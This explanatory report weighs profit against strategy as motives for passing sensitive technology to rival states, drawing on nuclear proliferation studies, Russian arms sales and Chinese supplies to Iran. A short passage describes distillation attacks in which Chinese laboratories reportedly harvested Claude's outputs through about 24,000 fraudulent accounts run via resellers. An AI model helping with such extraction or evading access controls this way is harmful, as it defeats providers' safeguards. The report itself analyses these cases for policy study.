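# Profit and Strategy as Motives for Transferring Sensitive Technology to Rival States

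## What separates a profit-driven transfer from a strategic one?

Governments, companies and individuals sometimes pass sensitive technology to a country that their own country or a stronger power considers a rival. Sensitive technology is technology that adds materially to military power and that its holders normally keep from rivals, such as uranium enrichment, missiles, advanced computer chips or the most capable AI models. The stronger power is often the dominant power of the time, the state most able to use force beyond its borders. Some suppliers want money, while others want to weaken a third country by strengthening its rival. Outsiders mostly see only the shipment, which looks the same in either case.

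China's trade with Iran in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the two motives apart. On 5 March, while American and Israeli forces were bombing Iran, a small firm called Xiamen Victory Technology sent a mass email saying it was "deeply shocked and outraged" by the attack and offering to sell the Limbach L550, a German-designed engine that Iran has used in its Shahed-136 attack drones. An American group that tracks Iranian weapons procurement received the email, apparently by accident. The Hindustan Times' *China is still supplying drone factories in Iran, Russia despite U.S. sanctions*, a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the email and the sender's assurance that the firm had exported no engines to Iran or Russia. The email doesn't show whether the firm was motivated by solidarity or sales, because a firm with no feelings about Iran would have had every reason to write the same thing.

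The motive is no easier to identify when a shipment goes through. Mint's *Iran has a secret weapon in its war with America*, another Journal report, describes a plane from China that landed in Tehran on the day Beijing was publicising its part in a temporary truce. Iranian customs data show that the plane carried a consignment for the Ministry of Defense, including electronic components that can be used in drones and missile guidance systems. Customs data list goods and recipients, so evidence of motive has to come from other sources.

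Analysts attribute different motives to similar transfers. The Atlantic Council's *From drones to rocket fuel, China and Russia are helping Iran* starts with commerce, describing how China buys sanctioned oil and sells dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), and how Western restrictions push the sanctioned countries into one another's supply chains. Rajagopalan's *Helping Iran, China is a Party in the War* covers much the same trade but stresses the interest that China, Russia and Iran share in undermining the United States and the order it leads. The two accounts overlap more than their emphases suggest, since Rajagopalan also mentions China's need for Iranian energy and past deals that exchanged weapons for oil.

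### Two situations

In the Iranian case, a third state, China, supplies the dominant power's rival. China is not at war with Iran and has little to fear from Iranian drones, and it may gain if the United States has to use ships and interceptors against them. When a seller supplies its own country's rival, as when an American company sells advanced chips to a Chinese buyer, the stronger recipient threatens the seller's own country. The seller's government therefore has little reason to want the transfer as a way to weaken another state. A private seller who sides with the buyer, such as a spy acting out of conviction, can still have a strategic motive, which is to weaken the home country.

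### The supplier's decision

Asking what a supplier really felt leads nowhere. A counterfactual question is more tractable: what would the supplier have done if one of the reasons had been missing? Suppose a supplier goes ahead whenever

R + B − E − pC > 0

where R is the revenue, B the value the supplier places on weakening a third state, E the harm it expects from a stronger recipient, p the chance of punishment and C the cost of that punishment. The supplier's own valuations count, whether or not they are sensible.

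Economists have modeled parts of this for decades. *The Economics of the International Arms Trade* (Levine, Sen and Smith, 1993) models suppliers whose welfare depends on the economic benefits of a sale and the security repercussions of what the recipient then does. *The Arms Trade and Arms Control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) likewise models a few suppliers who care about profits and security consequences. *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination* (García-Alonso and Hartley, 1999) describes such models as ones in which exports reduce the supplier's own security. These models include R and E but omit any gain from a rival's discomfort.

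The missing term comes from the study of nuclear proliferation. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2010) rejects the common view that states sell sensitive nuclear technology because they need cash. He argues that the spread of nuclear weapons mostly hurts states able to invade the new nuclear power, because they lose the ability to intervene and to make credible threats. A state too weak to invade loses neither, so its E is small, and if it shares an enemy with the recipient, its B is positive. Kroenig adds that a supplier under a superpower's protection risks antagonising its patron, so its C is large.

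Suppose R = 3, B = 2, E = 1 and pC = 3, in whatever unit the supplier uses. The sum is 1, so the transfer happens. Without the revenue the sum would be −2, and without the strategic gain it would be −1, so it takes both reasons to outweigh the harm and punishment, which total 4. Holding that total at 4 and varying the revenue and strategic gain produces four cases.

| R | B | Money alone (R − 4) | Strategy alone (B − 4) | Both (R + B − 4) | Type of transfer |
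|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | Profit-driven |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | 1 | 3 | Strategic |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Mixed motive: each reason enough |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | Mixed motive: neither enough alone |

A transfer is profit-driven if the supplier would have made it for the money alone. It is strategic if the supplier would have made it even without payment, for its effect on a third state's power. If both conditions are true, or if neither is true and the transfer still happens, the motive is mixed.

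These definitions depend on whether a reason would have been enough by itself, whereas the usual test of a cause is whether the event would have failed to occur without it. Guenther (2022) explains why philosophers find the usual test troublesome when causes overdetermine an effect. If two neurons fire and either would have excited a third, removing one changes nothing, so by symmetry neither seems to have caused anything. Likewise, in the third row of the table, the supplier would still deliver if only the money or only the rivalry were removed. An investigator who relied on the usual test would conclude that neither reason mattered, even though this is the case where the supplier had the most reason to act.

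A transfer's type depends on its cost as well as the supplier's wishes. If R, B and E stay at 3, 2 and 1 but weaker enforcement cuts expected punishment, pC, from 3 to 1.5, money alone is enough to motivate the transfer and strategy alone is not, so the transfer is profit-driven. If pC falls to 0.5, either reason alone is enough. Enforcement may be weakening in this way in the drone trade. Former Treasury officials and weapons analysts told the Journal that Chinese exporters once mislabelled some shipments to evade sanctions and in many instances no longer bother. A lower pC would explain that even if the exporters were no more sympathetic to Iran than before.

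The type of transfer matters for only some of the ways a government might stop it. In the worked example, raising the expected punishment by more than 1 stops the transfer, whichever reason weighed more. Paying the supplier to abstain works only in the first and fourth rows of the table, where the supplier would not make the transfer without the money. Settling the supplier's quarrel with the third state works in the second and fourth.

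These quantities are hard to observe. Nobody reports a figure for B, and R and B tend to rise together, because a buyer in an intense conflict pays more just when its victory would do the most damage to the supplier's rival. Some benefits are also hard to classify. García-Alonso and Hartley note that defence firms have high fixed research costs, so governments use exports to sustain their arms industries when orders at home shrink. The military value of a surviving arms factory belongs under R, even though it could be called a strategic motive, because it comes from being paid and would be the same if the buyer had no quarrel with anyone.

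### Sharing to make a rival safer

A supplier may also want neither money nor a weaker third state. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why nuclear states sometimes help rivals secure their arsenals. The classic device is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. American officials had reason to want Soviet weapons locked, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have hit the United States. In the formula, E is then negative because the recipient's improvement benefits the supplier, so the transfer can go ahead even if R and B are both zero.

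Help with safety can also help a rival in other ways. Ding finds that the nature of the technology matters a good deal. A supplier can explain a simple device in general terms, but a complex one requires close contact between weapons scientists, which puts design secrets at risk and depends on trust built up beforehand. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to AI and suggests that discussing risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer than giving technical help, which might advance Chinese capabilities as well as Chinese safety. Disagreement over any such proposal is therefore about whether E is positive or negative, and two people who both want to reduce the common danger can disagree about that.

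### Whose motive?

The supplier is seldom a single decision-maker, though it has been treated as one so far. García-Alonso and Hartley write a government's welfare as its domestic firm's profit minus the security harm from exports, weighted by how much the government cares about that harm. If the weight is zero, the government and the firm face the same problem. As the weight rises, their interests diverge. A machine-tool company will sell if it expects to gain 3 from a sale, bears none of the harm and faces an expected punishment of 1. Its government, which values the same sale at 1 in taxes and jobs and the harm at 4, would refuse.

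Their model also shows how a government that cares about security may still allow a sale. Two exporting countries each have one firm that can sell a high-quality or a low-quality version of a product, and the harm depends on the best quality that anyone sells. If one country allows the high-quality version, the other loses profit and gains no security by holding its own firm back. If one country restricts, a sufficiently worried government in the other will restrict too. Both countries restricting and both countries selling can therefore each be a stable outcome, which is the case for coordinated export controls. An outsider who sees both countries selling might attribute this to greed, even though each would have preferred that neither sold.

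A company's motive for selling and a government's motive for allowing the sale need to be judged separately. If a government allows a lucrative export because it hurts a rival, the company's sale is still profit-driven, but the government's choice is strategic. Evidence that officials knew about a transfer does not establish its motive either. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI judged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". That judgment does not show that the government directed the copying, or what either the firms or the officials wanted.

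For an individual, R may be a bribe or a commission and C a prison sentence, while the harm to the country matters little. This limits how far findings about states apply to individuals. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* summarises Kroenig's category of sensitive nuclear assistance as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material and fuel-cycle facilities. The category excludes a smuggler acting alone, so whether it covers transfers by someone like the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, depends on whether he was acting for the state.

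### The seller's motive and the buyer's purpose

Malizard and Pietri's *Trading Arms* describes sellers as moved by profit and by politics, while demand depends on the threats that buyers perceive. A drone factory needs engines to build drones, whether the engine-maker supports its cause or is selling for profit. Buyers nearly always have a military or political purpose, so that purpose does not show that the seller's motive was strategic.

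The gap is especially wide for AI models, and three terms help explain why. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law on advanced AI, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Model access means using a model that stays on the provider's computers, through an account or a programming interface, and the provider can cut it off. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor with access can use the same method to acquire some of a model's abilities without the weights.

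In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting training data from Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic is an interested party, but its account is specific. It says the laboratories gained access through commercial resellers, who buy access and sell it on. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The laboratories wanted training data, while the resellers were selling access to whoever paid.

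The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before Congress, considers the buyer's purpose but not the seller's motive. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The party that queries the model commits the offence only if the extraction serves to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, and officials may infer that purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries. The definition of a foreign reseller requires that it knowingly and intentionally provide accounts that let excluded users in, whether for money or out of loyalty to Beijing.

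## Do shared enemies explain who exports nuclear technology?

Nuclear exports are a good case for trying to separate profit from strategy, because the important transfers are few and scholars have listed them. They can compare the countries that supplied technology with those that could have but didn't. Kroenig offers the most developed explanation. In terms of the formula above, he argues that strategic gain, harm and punishment largely decide who supplies whom, and that revenue adds little.

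### Why a new nuclear power worries strong states more

Scholars have long disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world safer or more dangerous. Kroenig (2009), in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, objects that both sides look at the total effect on all states and overlook how much more some lose than others. His theory rests on a state's ability to invade, which depends on the target. Relative to Iran, the United States and any neighbour able to invade are powerful, while every other country is weak, however rich.

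When another country acquires nuclear weapons, a strong state loses the option to intervene there and the threats that depend on it. It may also be drawn into crises between the new nuclear power and its neighbours, while a state without the means to send troops can stay out. It has to spend diplomatic, military and intelligence resources on stopping proliferation and watching the countries that acquire weapons. Its promises of protection also bring it less influence, since a country with its own arsenal has less need of a protector.

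Kroenig predicts that suppliers will seldom help countries they could invade, will more often help countries with which they share an enemy, and will hold back if they rely on a superpower for their security. The superpower presses the states it protects not to help because it can intervene almost anywhere, so proliferation almost anywhere harms its interests to some degree.

Of these conditions, only a shared enemy gives a supplier a reason to transfer technology. The other two only make a transfer less risky, whatever the supplier hopes to get from it. A government that cared only about cash would also prefer customers it never expected to fight, and would sell more freely if it had no patron to annoy. Evidence that suppliers tend to be weak and unprotected therefore fits profit-driven transfers about as well as strategic ones. A shared enemy is better evidence of strategy, but still imperfect.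 It raises B, but it also lowers E, because a bomb aimed at a common enemy is less likely to be aimed at the seller.

### The statistical test

Kroenig tested the predictions in the *American Political Science Review* in 2009, using a new dataset on sensitive nuclear transfers. According to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from a graduate training programme he took part in, the dataset covers 1951 to 2000. The potential suppliers are nuclear-armed states and states that had mastered parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, and the potential recipients are all states without nuclear weapons. The 2009 article cites the standard datasets on alliances, rivalries, military capabilities, trade and national income, as well as a form of logistic regression (a method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome) designed for very rare events.

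Kroenig found support for all three predictions. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a summary on a political science site, also reports that countries that had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, supplied less. Economic motives had only a small influence, and IGERT includes dependence on trade among them. This result went against a suggestion in the *New York Times* that France had helped Israel because the two countries had substantial commercial ties.

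A companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), lists the transfers. It includes a transfer only if at least two sources confirm it, and leaves out research and power reactors, bombers and missiles. The list covers six suppliers and twelve recipients, which form fourteen supplier-recipient pairs.

| Supplier | Recipients, with the year help began | Recipient of a weapon design |
|---|---|---|
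| Soviet Union | China (1958) | None |
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) | Israel |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) | None |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) | None |
| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984–95), Algeria (1986) | Pakistan |
| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) | Libya; suspected for Iran and North Korea |

In the companion article, Kroenig estimates that sensitive assistance raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 percent, after allowing for income, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors. The test uses 5,901 observations from 156 countries, each covering one country in one year. The estimate measures how assistance affects the recipient, so it doesn't show why suppliers provided it.

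The link between receiving sensitive help and acquiring nuclear weapons is also fragile, because only three countries in the period did both: Israel, China and Pakistan. Kroenig reports that the result survived when he removed any one of them but lost statistical significance when he removed any two. He finds this unsurprising, since only one positive case then remains. The export test has more positive cases, but fourteen is still few compared with all the transfers that could have happened and did not.

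In a made-up example, ten possible suppliers and a hundred possible recipients over fifty years make 50,000 combinations of supplier, recipient and year. Suppose that a tenth of these involve a shared enemy, and that seven of the fourteen transfers fall within that tenth. Transfers are then nine times as frequent where there is a shared enemy. If we reclassify three of the seven pairs as having no real enemy in common, the ratio drops to 3.6. Transfers are still more frequent with a shared enemy, but most of the effect's size depended on three historical judgements. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* makes the general point that in studies with so few cases, small changes in how researchers classify events can weaken the findings or even reverse them.

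Some of Kroenig's own classifications are close calls. He lists Egypt as a recipient of French help with plutonium reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. In the same article, he also uses Egypt as his example of a country that suppliers repeatedly rebuffed and that therefore has only a rudimentary civilian programme. Both descriptions may be defensible, because the French help may have been slight, but a yes-or-no variable doesn't distinguish slight help from substantial help.

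Secrecy is another possible source of error. Kroenig replies that nuclear programmes are hard to hide and that secret transfers usually come to light within a few years. This argument is more convincing for an enrichment plant, which takes years to build, than for a set of drawings.

### Three transfers that led to bombs

The shared-enemy explanation is strongest for the three transfers that Kroenig describes at length, each of which helped create a new nuclear power.

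Between 1958 and 1960, the Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians and supplied key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and for plutonium reprocessing at Jiuquan. According to Kroenig, Moscow "loaned" these components, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 and wanted China to be better able to deter one. This is about the closest historical match to the definition of a strategic transfer, since the Soviet Union received little or no payment and had a third state in mind.

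Soviet nuclear help to China fits the rest of the theory poorly, though. The Soviet Union was a superpower with a long land border with China, so by Kroenig's first prediction it should have been among the last states to help. Having a shared enemy evidently outweighed the danger for a while. Moscow ended its help in 1960, as relations with Beijing deteriorated, and China tested a bomb four years later. One can read the reversal as support for the theory, with E overtaking B once China looked less like an ally, but a theory that can explain both the help and its withdrawal doesn't rule out very much.

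Moscow may also have wanted to keep China loyal. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), an account of work by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, describes how both superpowers gave up secrecy in the 1950s and began to share nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. Soon afterwards, the superpowers worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which places safeguards on nuclear assistance. Nuclear aid that holds an alliance together has a strategic purpose, but the supplier's benefit need not come from the recipient's bomb, since grain or aircraft might have kept China just as loyal.

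France's help to Israel fits the shared-enemy explanation better. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next several years France built a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon. In the talk reported by the Wilson Center, Kroenig attributed France's help to its war against an independence movement in Algeria. An Israeli bomb, he argued, would restrain Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, whose pan-Arab ambitions threatened French interests in the region.

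The United States is a useful comparison because it too was friendly towards Israel and had the technology, but it turned down Israeli requests and tried to stop the French. A 1963 American intelligence estimate warned that a regional clash might escalate by accident into one between the superpowers. France, which could no longer dominate the Middle East, had less reason to worry about being drawn in. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries also differed in other ways. France was building its own arsenal at the time, for instance, and so may have had fewer scruples about anyone else's.

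American opposition was also not absolute. Washington settled for brief, closely managed visits to Dimona, and in the 1980s it put Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan's bomb. A later article by Kroenig considers the alternative explanation that states oppose proliferation to their enemies and mind it less when friends acquire the bomb. If friendship explains much of states' behavior, a supplier might help an ally without considering whom the bomb would restrain.

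China's help to Pakistan was the most complete of the three. Between 1981 and 1986, China transferred enrichment technology, a weapon design and significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was running, which mattered because enrichment takes experience that engineers cannot get from drawings. The centrifuges spin at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often lose control of them. Analysts believe that Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990. Both countries had fought India, and a nuclear-armed Pakistan would force India to guard against Pakistan as well as China.

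China did receive something in return. A review of Kroenig's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* describes China's gift to Pakistan of 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, twice what international regulators treat as enough for a basic bomb, and says that China obtained knowledge of centrifuges from Pakistan. That knowledge counts as a return, so R was above zero. It is less certain whether China would have gone ahead without it, but the rivalry with India makes that likely. If so, and if centrifuge knowledge alone would not have been enough to motivate the transfer, then the transfer was strategic even though China got something in return.

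### Sales without an obvious enemy

Six of the fourteen pairs look quite different. Between 1971 and 1980, France began sensitive transfers to Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt; Italy began one to Iraq; and West Germany began one to Brazil. It is difficult to name a shared enemy against which a Brazilian bomb would have helped West Germany. France and Japan both sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, but so did dozens of other pairs of countries that exchanged nothing sensitive. Egypt is the oddest recipient. France had armed Israel partly to restrain Egypt, but it began helping Egypt two decades later, after Nasser had died and Egypt had made peace with Israel.

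The suppliers were also American allies, and West Germany and Italy relied heavily on American protection, which on Kroenig's account should have held them back. *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar 2018), a history of American efforts to curb these exports between 1974 and 1978, describes how France and West Germany resisted and pursued both commercial and strategic interests through nuclear assistance to countries including Pakistan, Brazil and India. The sales meet only one of Kroenig's conditions, that none of the three suppliers could easily have invaded its customers. This made the sales safe but gave the suppliers no reason to make them, and revenue is the obvious candidate for that reason.

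The transfers of weapon designs in the table support the same conclusion. None of the six European sales of the 1970s included a design. France gave one to Israel and China gave one to Pakistan, the two recipients whose bombs would most plausibly have served their suppliers' interests. A company can sell a plant because it has a civilian use and a catalogue price. A supplier that includes a weapon design wants the customer to have the bomb, or at least doesn't mind. Libya is the exception, since its design came from Pakistan through A. Q. Khan's network, which charged its customers.

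According to IGERT, Kroenig accepts that states sometimes provide nuclear assistance for economic gain, but not when doing so undermines their own security. This position is sensible, but weaker than the claim that strategy drives the transfers. It explains why suppliers refuse dangerous customers, but not why they deal with the rest. The European sales could all have been made for profit and still be consistent with it.

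Kroenig also replies, in *Importing the Bomb*, that recipients have often obtained large amounts of sensitive material and technology at little or no cost because suppliers had a strategic interest in helping. Where the record shows a gift, this is strong evidence of a strategic motive. But it applies mostly to cases like Soviet aid to China in 1958, and we can't infer from such a gift why a supplier signed a contract with Brazil in 1979.

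Economic variables failed in the statistical analysis, but that could happen even if money mattered. One possible reason is that they describe the whole country rather than the company selling the reactor. If a country has a national income of $500 billion and its reactor company has yearly sales of $1 billion, a $500 million nuclear contract is a tenth of one percent of national income, too little to show in any measure of the country's economic need. But it is half a year's sales for the company, and it may decide whether the ministry that owns the company can keep a factory open. Measures of trade dependence miss this too, because a country can trade very little overall and still have one firm that badly needs an order.

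A motive that all suppliers share cannot explain why some of them sell and others do not. If every supplier wants the money, that desire will predict nothing in a regression, and only factors that vary, such as enemies and alliances, will appear to matter. Money could still be necessary for every sale, but a correlation across countries would not show it.

A state too weak to send troops abroad is also often short of foreign currency, so the same facts may indicate both a low E and a high need for R. This objection applies to North Korea but not to France, Italy or West Germany, which were rich. Kroenig presents North Korea as the standard example of the view he rejects, a country desperate enough to sell anything for hard currency. Good Authority quotes him warning that North Korea may supply sensitive technology because the Soviet collapse left it with no powerful protector to antagonise.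 Both theories predict that North Korea will sell, so a North Korean sale would not be evidence for one over the other.

Pakistan's transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea pose a similar problem. Kroenig argues that senior officials backed them to complicate American strategy, a claim examined below in the discussion of companies and officials. If officials did not back the transfers, the test loses three of its fourteen pairs and several of the shared enemies.

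### Civilian nuclear trade

Ordinary nuclear commerce offers many more cases, and is where one would most expect money to outweigh strategy. Matthew Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), studied agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation, which cover areas such as research reactors, fuel and training. He found that security ties shaped these agreements too. Suppliers favoured their military allies, which keeps alliances strong, and countries with which they shared an enemy. Militarised conflict between two countries made cooperation less likely.

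Fuhrmann's reasoning about shared enemies differs slightly from Kroenig's. He argues that civilian aid builds a friendship with a country that can help to balance a threatening state, and that it distracts the threatening state from the supplier by making it worry that its enemy might one day build a bomb. He also proposed that suppliers would favour enemies of the superpowers, since the strongest states threaten everyone. He illustrates the shared-enemy motive with the 2005 American agreement with India, in which the United States offered fuel and reactor components to a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The justification given to Congress described India as a rising power and a natural partner, which Fuhrmann reads as a sign that Washington wanted a counterweight to China. American companies also stood to gain from the sales, so the example shows a strategic motive but doesn't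 show that it was the only one.

Concern about proliferation did little to restrain suppliers. Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Suppliers may have been helping friends in dangerous regions, but the pattern also fits a market in which the countries that want the technology most, for whatever purpose, are the best customers. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann added that democracies use civilian nuclear aid to strengthen other democracies, a motive that requires neither a shared enemy nor profit.

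Fuhrmann's dissertation examines three relationships that his statistical model predicted (American cooperation with Iran, Soviet cooperation with Libya and Canadian cooperation with India) and ten that it did not. Three of those ten, Italy's cooperation with Iraq, West Germany's with Brazil and China's with Algeria, also appear on Kroenig's list of sensitive transfers. The security variables therefore failed to predict several of the relationships that transferred the most dangerous technology, including two of the European sales that lack an obvious shared enemy.

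Fuhrmann noticed from the ten failures that new suppliers might behave differently from established ones and that oil producers might receive more help. Three of the failures involved Iraq as the recipient, and Algeria and Indonesia also exported oil. He tested both ideas on the larger dataset and found no significant support for either, which makes him more confident in his main argument.

A pattern spotted in ten unexplained cases is often a coincidence, so it is right to test the oil pattern on fresh data. The test is fair for civilian trade in general but less decisive for the unexplained cases themselves. Oil might tempt a supplier only when its allies and enemies give it no reason to act either way, and an average over all agreements would dilute an effect limited to those few cases.

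Kroenig and Fuhrmann also disagree about which kinds of nuclear assistance are dangerous. Fuhrmann concludes that civilian cooperation makes countries more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire bombs, because it leaves them with trained people and dual-use equipment. Kroenig found that countries receiving help with building reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that some may have given up the chance of a bomb in exchange for help with energy. The two studies define assistance differently, so both results may hold, but the definitions also affect which countries count as suppliers. Canada's help to India, for example, counts as cooperation for Fuhrmann but not as sensitive assistance for Kroenig.

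### Competition among sellers

Both Kroenig and Fuhrmann treat a transfer as one supplier's decision about one recipient. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), starts from the observation that other suppliers are usually ready to make the same sale. Her theory has three kinds of participant. Suppliers sell nuclear materials, equipment and training. The buyers she studies want either a bomb or the ability to make one at short notice. The great powers act as "thwarters", who try to block sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and to attach safeguards to other sales.

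A buyer gains from having several sellers to choose from, though one credible rival offer is often enough to win concessions from a seller. Even a supplier negotiating alone knows that the customer could go elsewhere. The buyer uses this to get a lower price, a better product and looser terms of use, which matter most for weapons. A seller that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

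Gheorghe holds that market share is the main goal of nearly all suppliers. Citing Kroenig and Fuhrmann, she accepts that security, prestige, domestic politics and especially profit also influence them, but she thinks a seller needs a place in the market before it can pursue anything else. In this report, market share belongs mostly under R, as money that a seller expects later. It can also serve strategy, since a government needs customers before it can influence what they do.

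Competition also changes how a supplier calculates harm, much as in García-Alonso and Hartley's model of two exporting countries. France might refuse to sell a plant if it were the only seller, but if West Germany would sell the customer a similar one anyway, a French sale adds almost no harm.

Strategy also matters among the great powers. Gheorghe argues that they control the nuclear market best when there is only one of them, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several. She also argues that they cooperate less as their rivalry intensifies. She divides the record into three periods. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were mostly too hostile to work together. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, after relations had improved. Between 1991 and 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, one state acquired nuclear weapons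 and one gave them up.

Sensitive transfers became more frequent just as new nuclear powers became rarer. Of the fourteen pairs on Kroenig's list, four began by 1974, eight between 1975 and 1990, and two later. This could be because competition among sellers produced the offers, while pressure from the great powers kept many of them from leading to a bomb. France, for instance, abandoned its reprocessing contract with Pakistan in 1978 after American objections. Pakistan still acquired its weapon with help from China, which shared Pakistan's enemy and did not depend on the United States.

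Gheorghe expects proliferation to increase as the world moves towards several competing great powers, because they will find it harder to regulate the market together. On her account, a supplier with no strategic aims could then sell more easily, because states with such aims could no longer agree to stop it.

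## Were Russia's sales to China and Iran business, or balancing against the United States?

Gheorghe treats the great powers as policing the nuclear market, but they can also be sellers in it. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia sold fighter aircraft to China and, over American objections, agreed to build a nuclear reactor for Iran. Russia was also desperately short of money, and political scientists have argued ever since about whether it was raising cash or trying to constrain the United States.

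### The soft-balancing claim

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the others will arm themselves or form alliances against it. After the Cold War, the other major powers did neither against the United States. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), the political scientist T. V. Paul explained that Russia, China and other major powers did not fear an American conquest, because some had nuclear weapons and Washington had been careful not to back separatists on Russian, Chinese or Indian territory. American military interventions still worried them, above all the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

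Paul argues that they turned to soft balancing, which means limiting a dominant power without military alliances or an arms build-up. They formed loose diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, and left open the possibility of stronger measures. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, likewise described major powers using international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy "to delay, frustrate, and undermine U.S. policies". He warned that if the United States kept waging preventive wars, soft balancing could prepare the way for military balancing.

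The standard example of soft balancing was the refusal of France, Germany, Russia and China to authorise the invasion of Iraq. Paul, He and Wivel (2025) recall that this refusal led scholars such as Pape and Paul to adopt the term. Arms sales came into the debate because Paul, in other work, and the political scientist Stephen Walt had also described Russia's partnerships with China and India as soft balancing. Walt and Pape applied the term to Russia's support for Iran as well.

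Arms sales do not fit the idea of soft balancing well. Paul says that states balance softly when the dominant power cannot easily retaliate, either because their efforts are not overt or because they do not directly challenge its military position. Fighter jets delivered to China are hard to hide, and they could one day fight American aircraft over the Taiwan Strait. If Russia sold them to weaken the United States, it was doing something closer to traditional military balancing, but through China's forces.

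### Four other explanations

In the best-known reply, *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) accepted that other countries often obstruct the United States. But they argued that proponents of soft balancing had never considered any other explanation for this, and they offered four.

A government may want the economic gains, for the whole country or a powerful industry. It may be dealing with regional security problems, such as terrorism or an unstable border, that have nothing to do with American power. It may think a particular American policy is a mistake and be bargaining to change it. Or its leaders may find that standing up to Washington wins votes. In all four cases the United States ends up more constrained, although that was not the purpose.

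Brooks and Wohlforth give little weight to what leaders say, since leaders with any of these motives can talk of a "multipolar world". A government that wants export earnings may prefer to present its sales as resistance to American dominance, while one that is balancing may keep quiet about it. Brooks and Wohlforth instead judge behaviour, asking whether a policy does anything significant to shift power against the United States and what a government will give up for that shift.

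A supplier reveals a good deal about B, the value it places on weakening a third state, when it makes a sale that loses money or damages a relationship it needs. It reveals very little if it sells only when the price is right and Washington does not mind much.

### Fighter jets for China

Brooks and Wohlforth consider Russia's partnerships with India and especially China in some respects the strongest case for soft balancing, because the arms sales shifted military power against the United States. China's forces could use most of what Russia's factories were able to make, while Russia's own forces could not.

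*The Arms Trade in Russian-Chinese Relations* (Donaldson and Donaldson, 2003) describes the main deals. In May 1991 Moscow agreed to sell China 24 Su-27 fighters, which are comparable to the American F-15. China reportedly paid only 35 percent of the price in hard currency and the rest in food and consumer goods. In 1995 China agreed to pay about $1.4 billion for the technology and licences to build the Su-27 itself, and in 1999 it ordered 40 to 60 of the more versatile Su-30s for over $2 billion. It also bought submarines, air-defence missiles and destroyers armed with supersonic missiles.

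As China's dollar surpluses grew over the decade, Russian negotiators insisted on hard currency in place of barter. A seller that raises its demands as the customer gets richer is behaving commercially. In 1958, by contrast, Moscow "loaned" China parts for its nuclear plants.

Russia's arms industry badly needed export revenue. According to Russian government figures cited by Donaldson and Donaldson, 2.5 million of its 6.1 million workers left between 1991 and 1995, and in 1996 it was using a tenth of its capacity. The state had not paid for orders it had placed, and by early 1998 it owed defence firms 18.5 trillion rubles. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, only 10 percent of these firms received any state orders in 2001. Exports reportedly brought in half of the industry's revenue in 1995, and China and India together later bought about 70 percent of the industry's exports.

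Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that Moscow would be just as eager to sell if the United States cut its defence spending by two-thirds. This seems right for the 1990s, and it implies that the sales count as profit-driven transfers, since Russia would have made them for the money alone.

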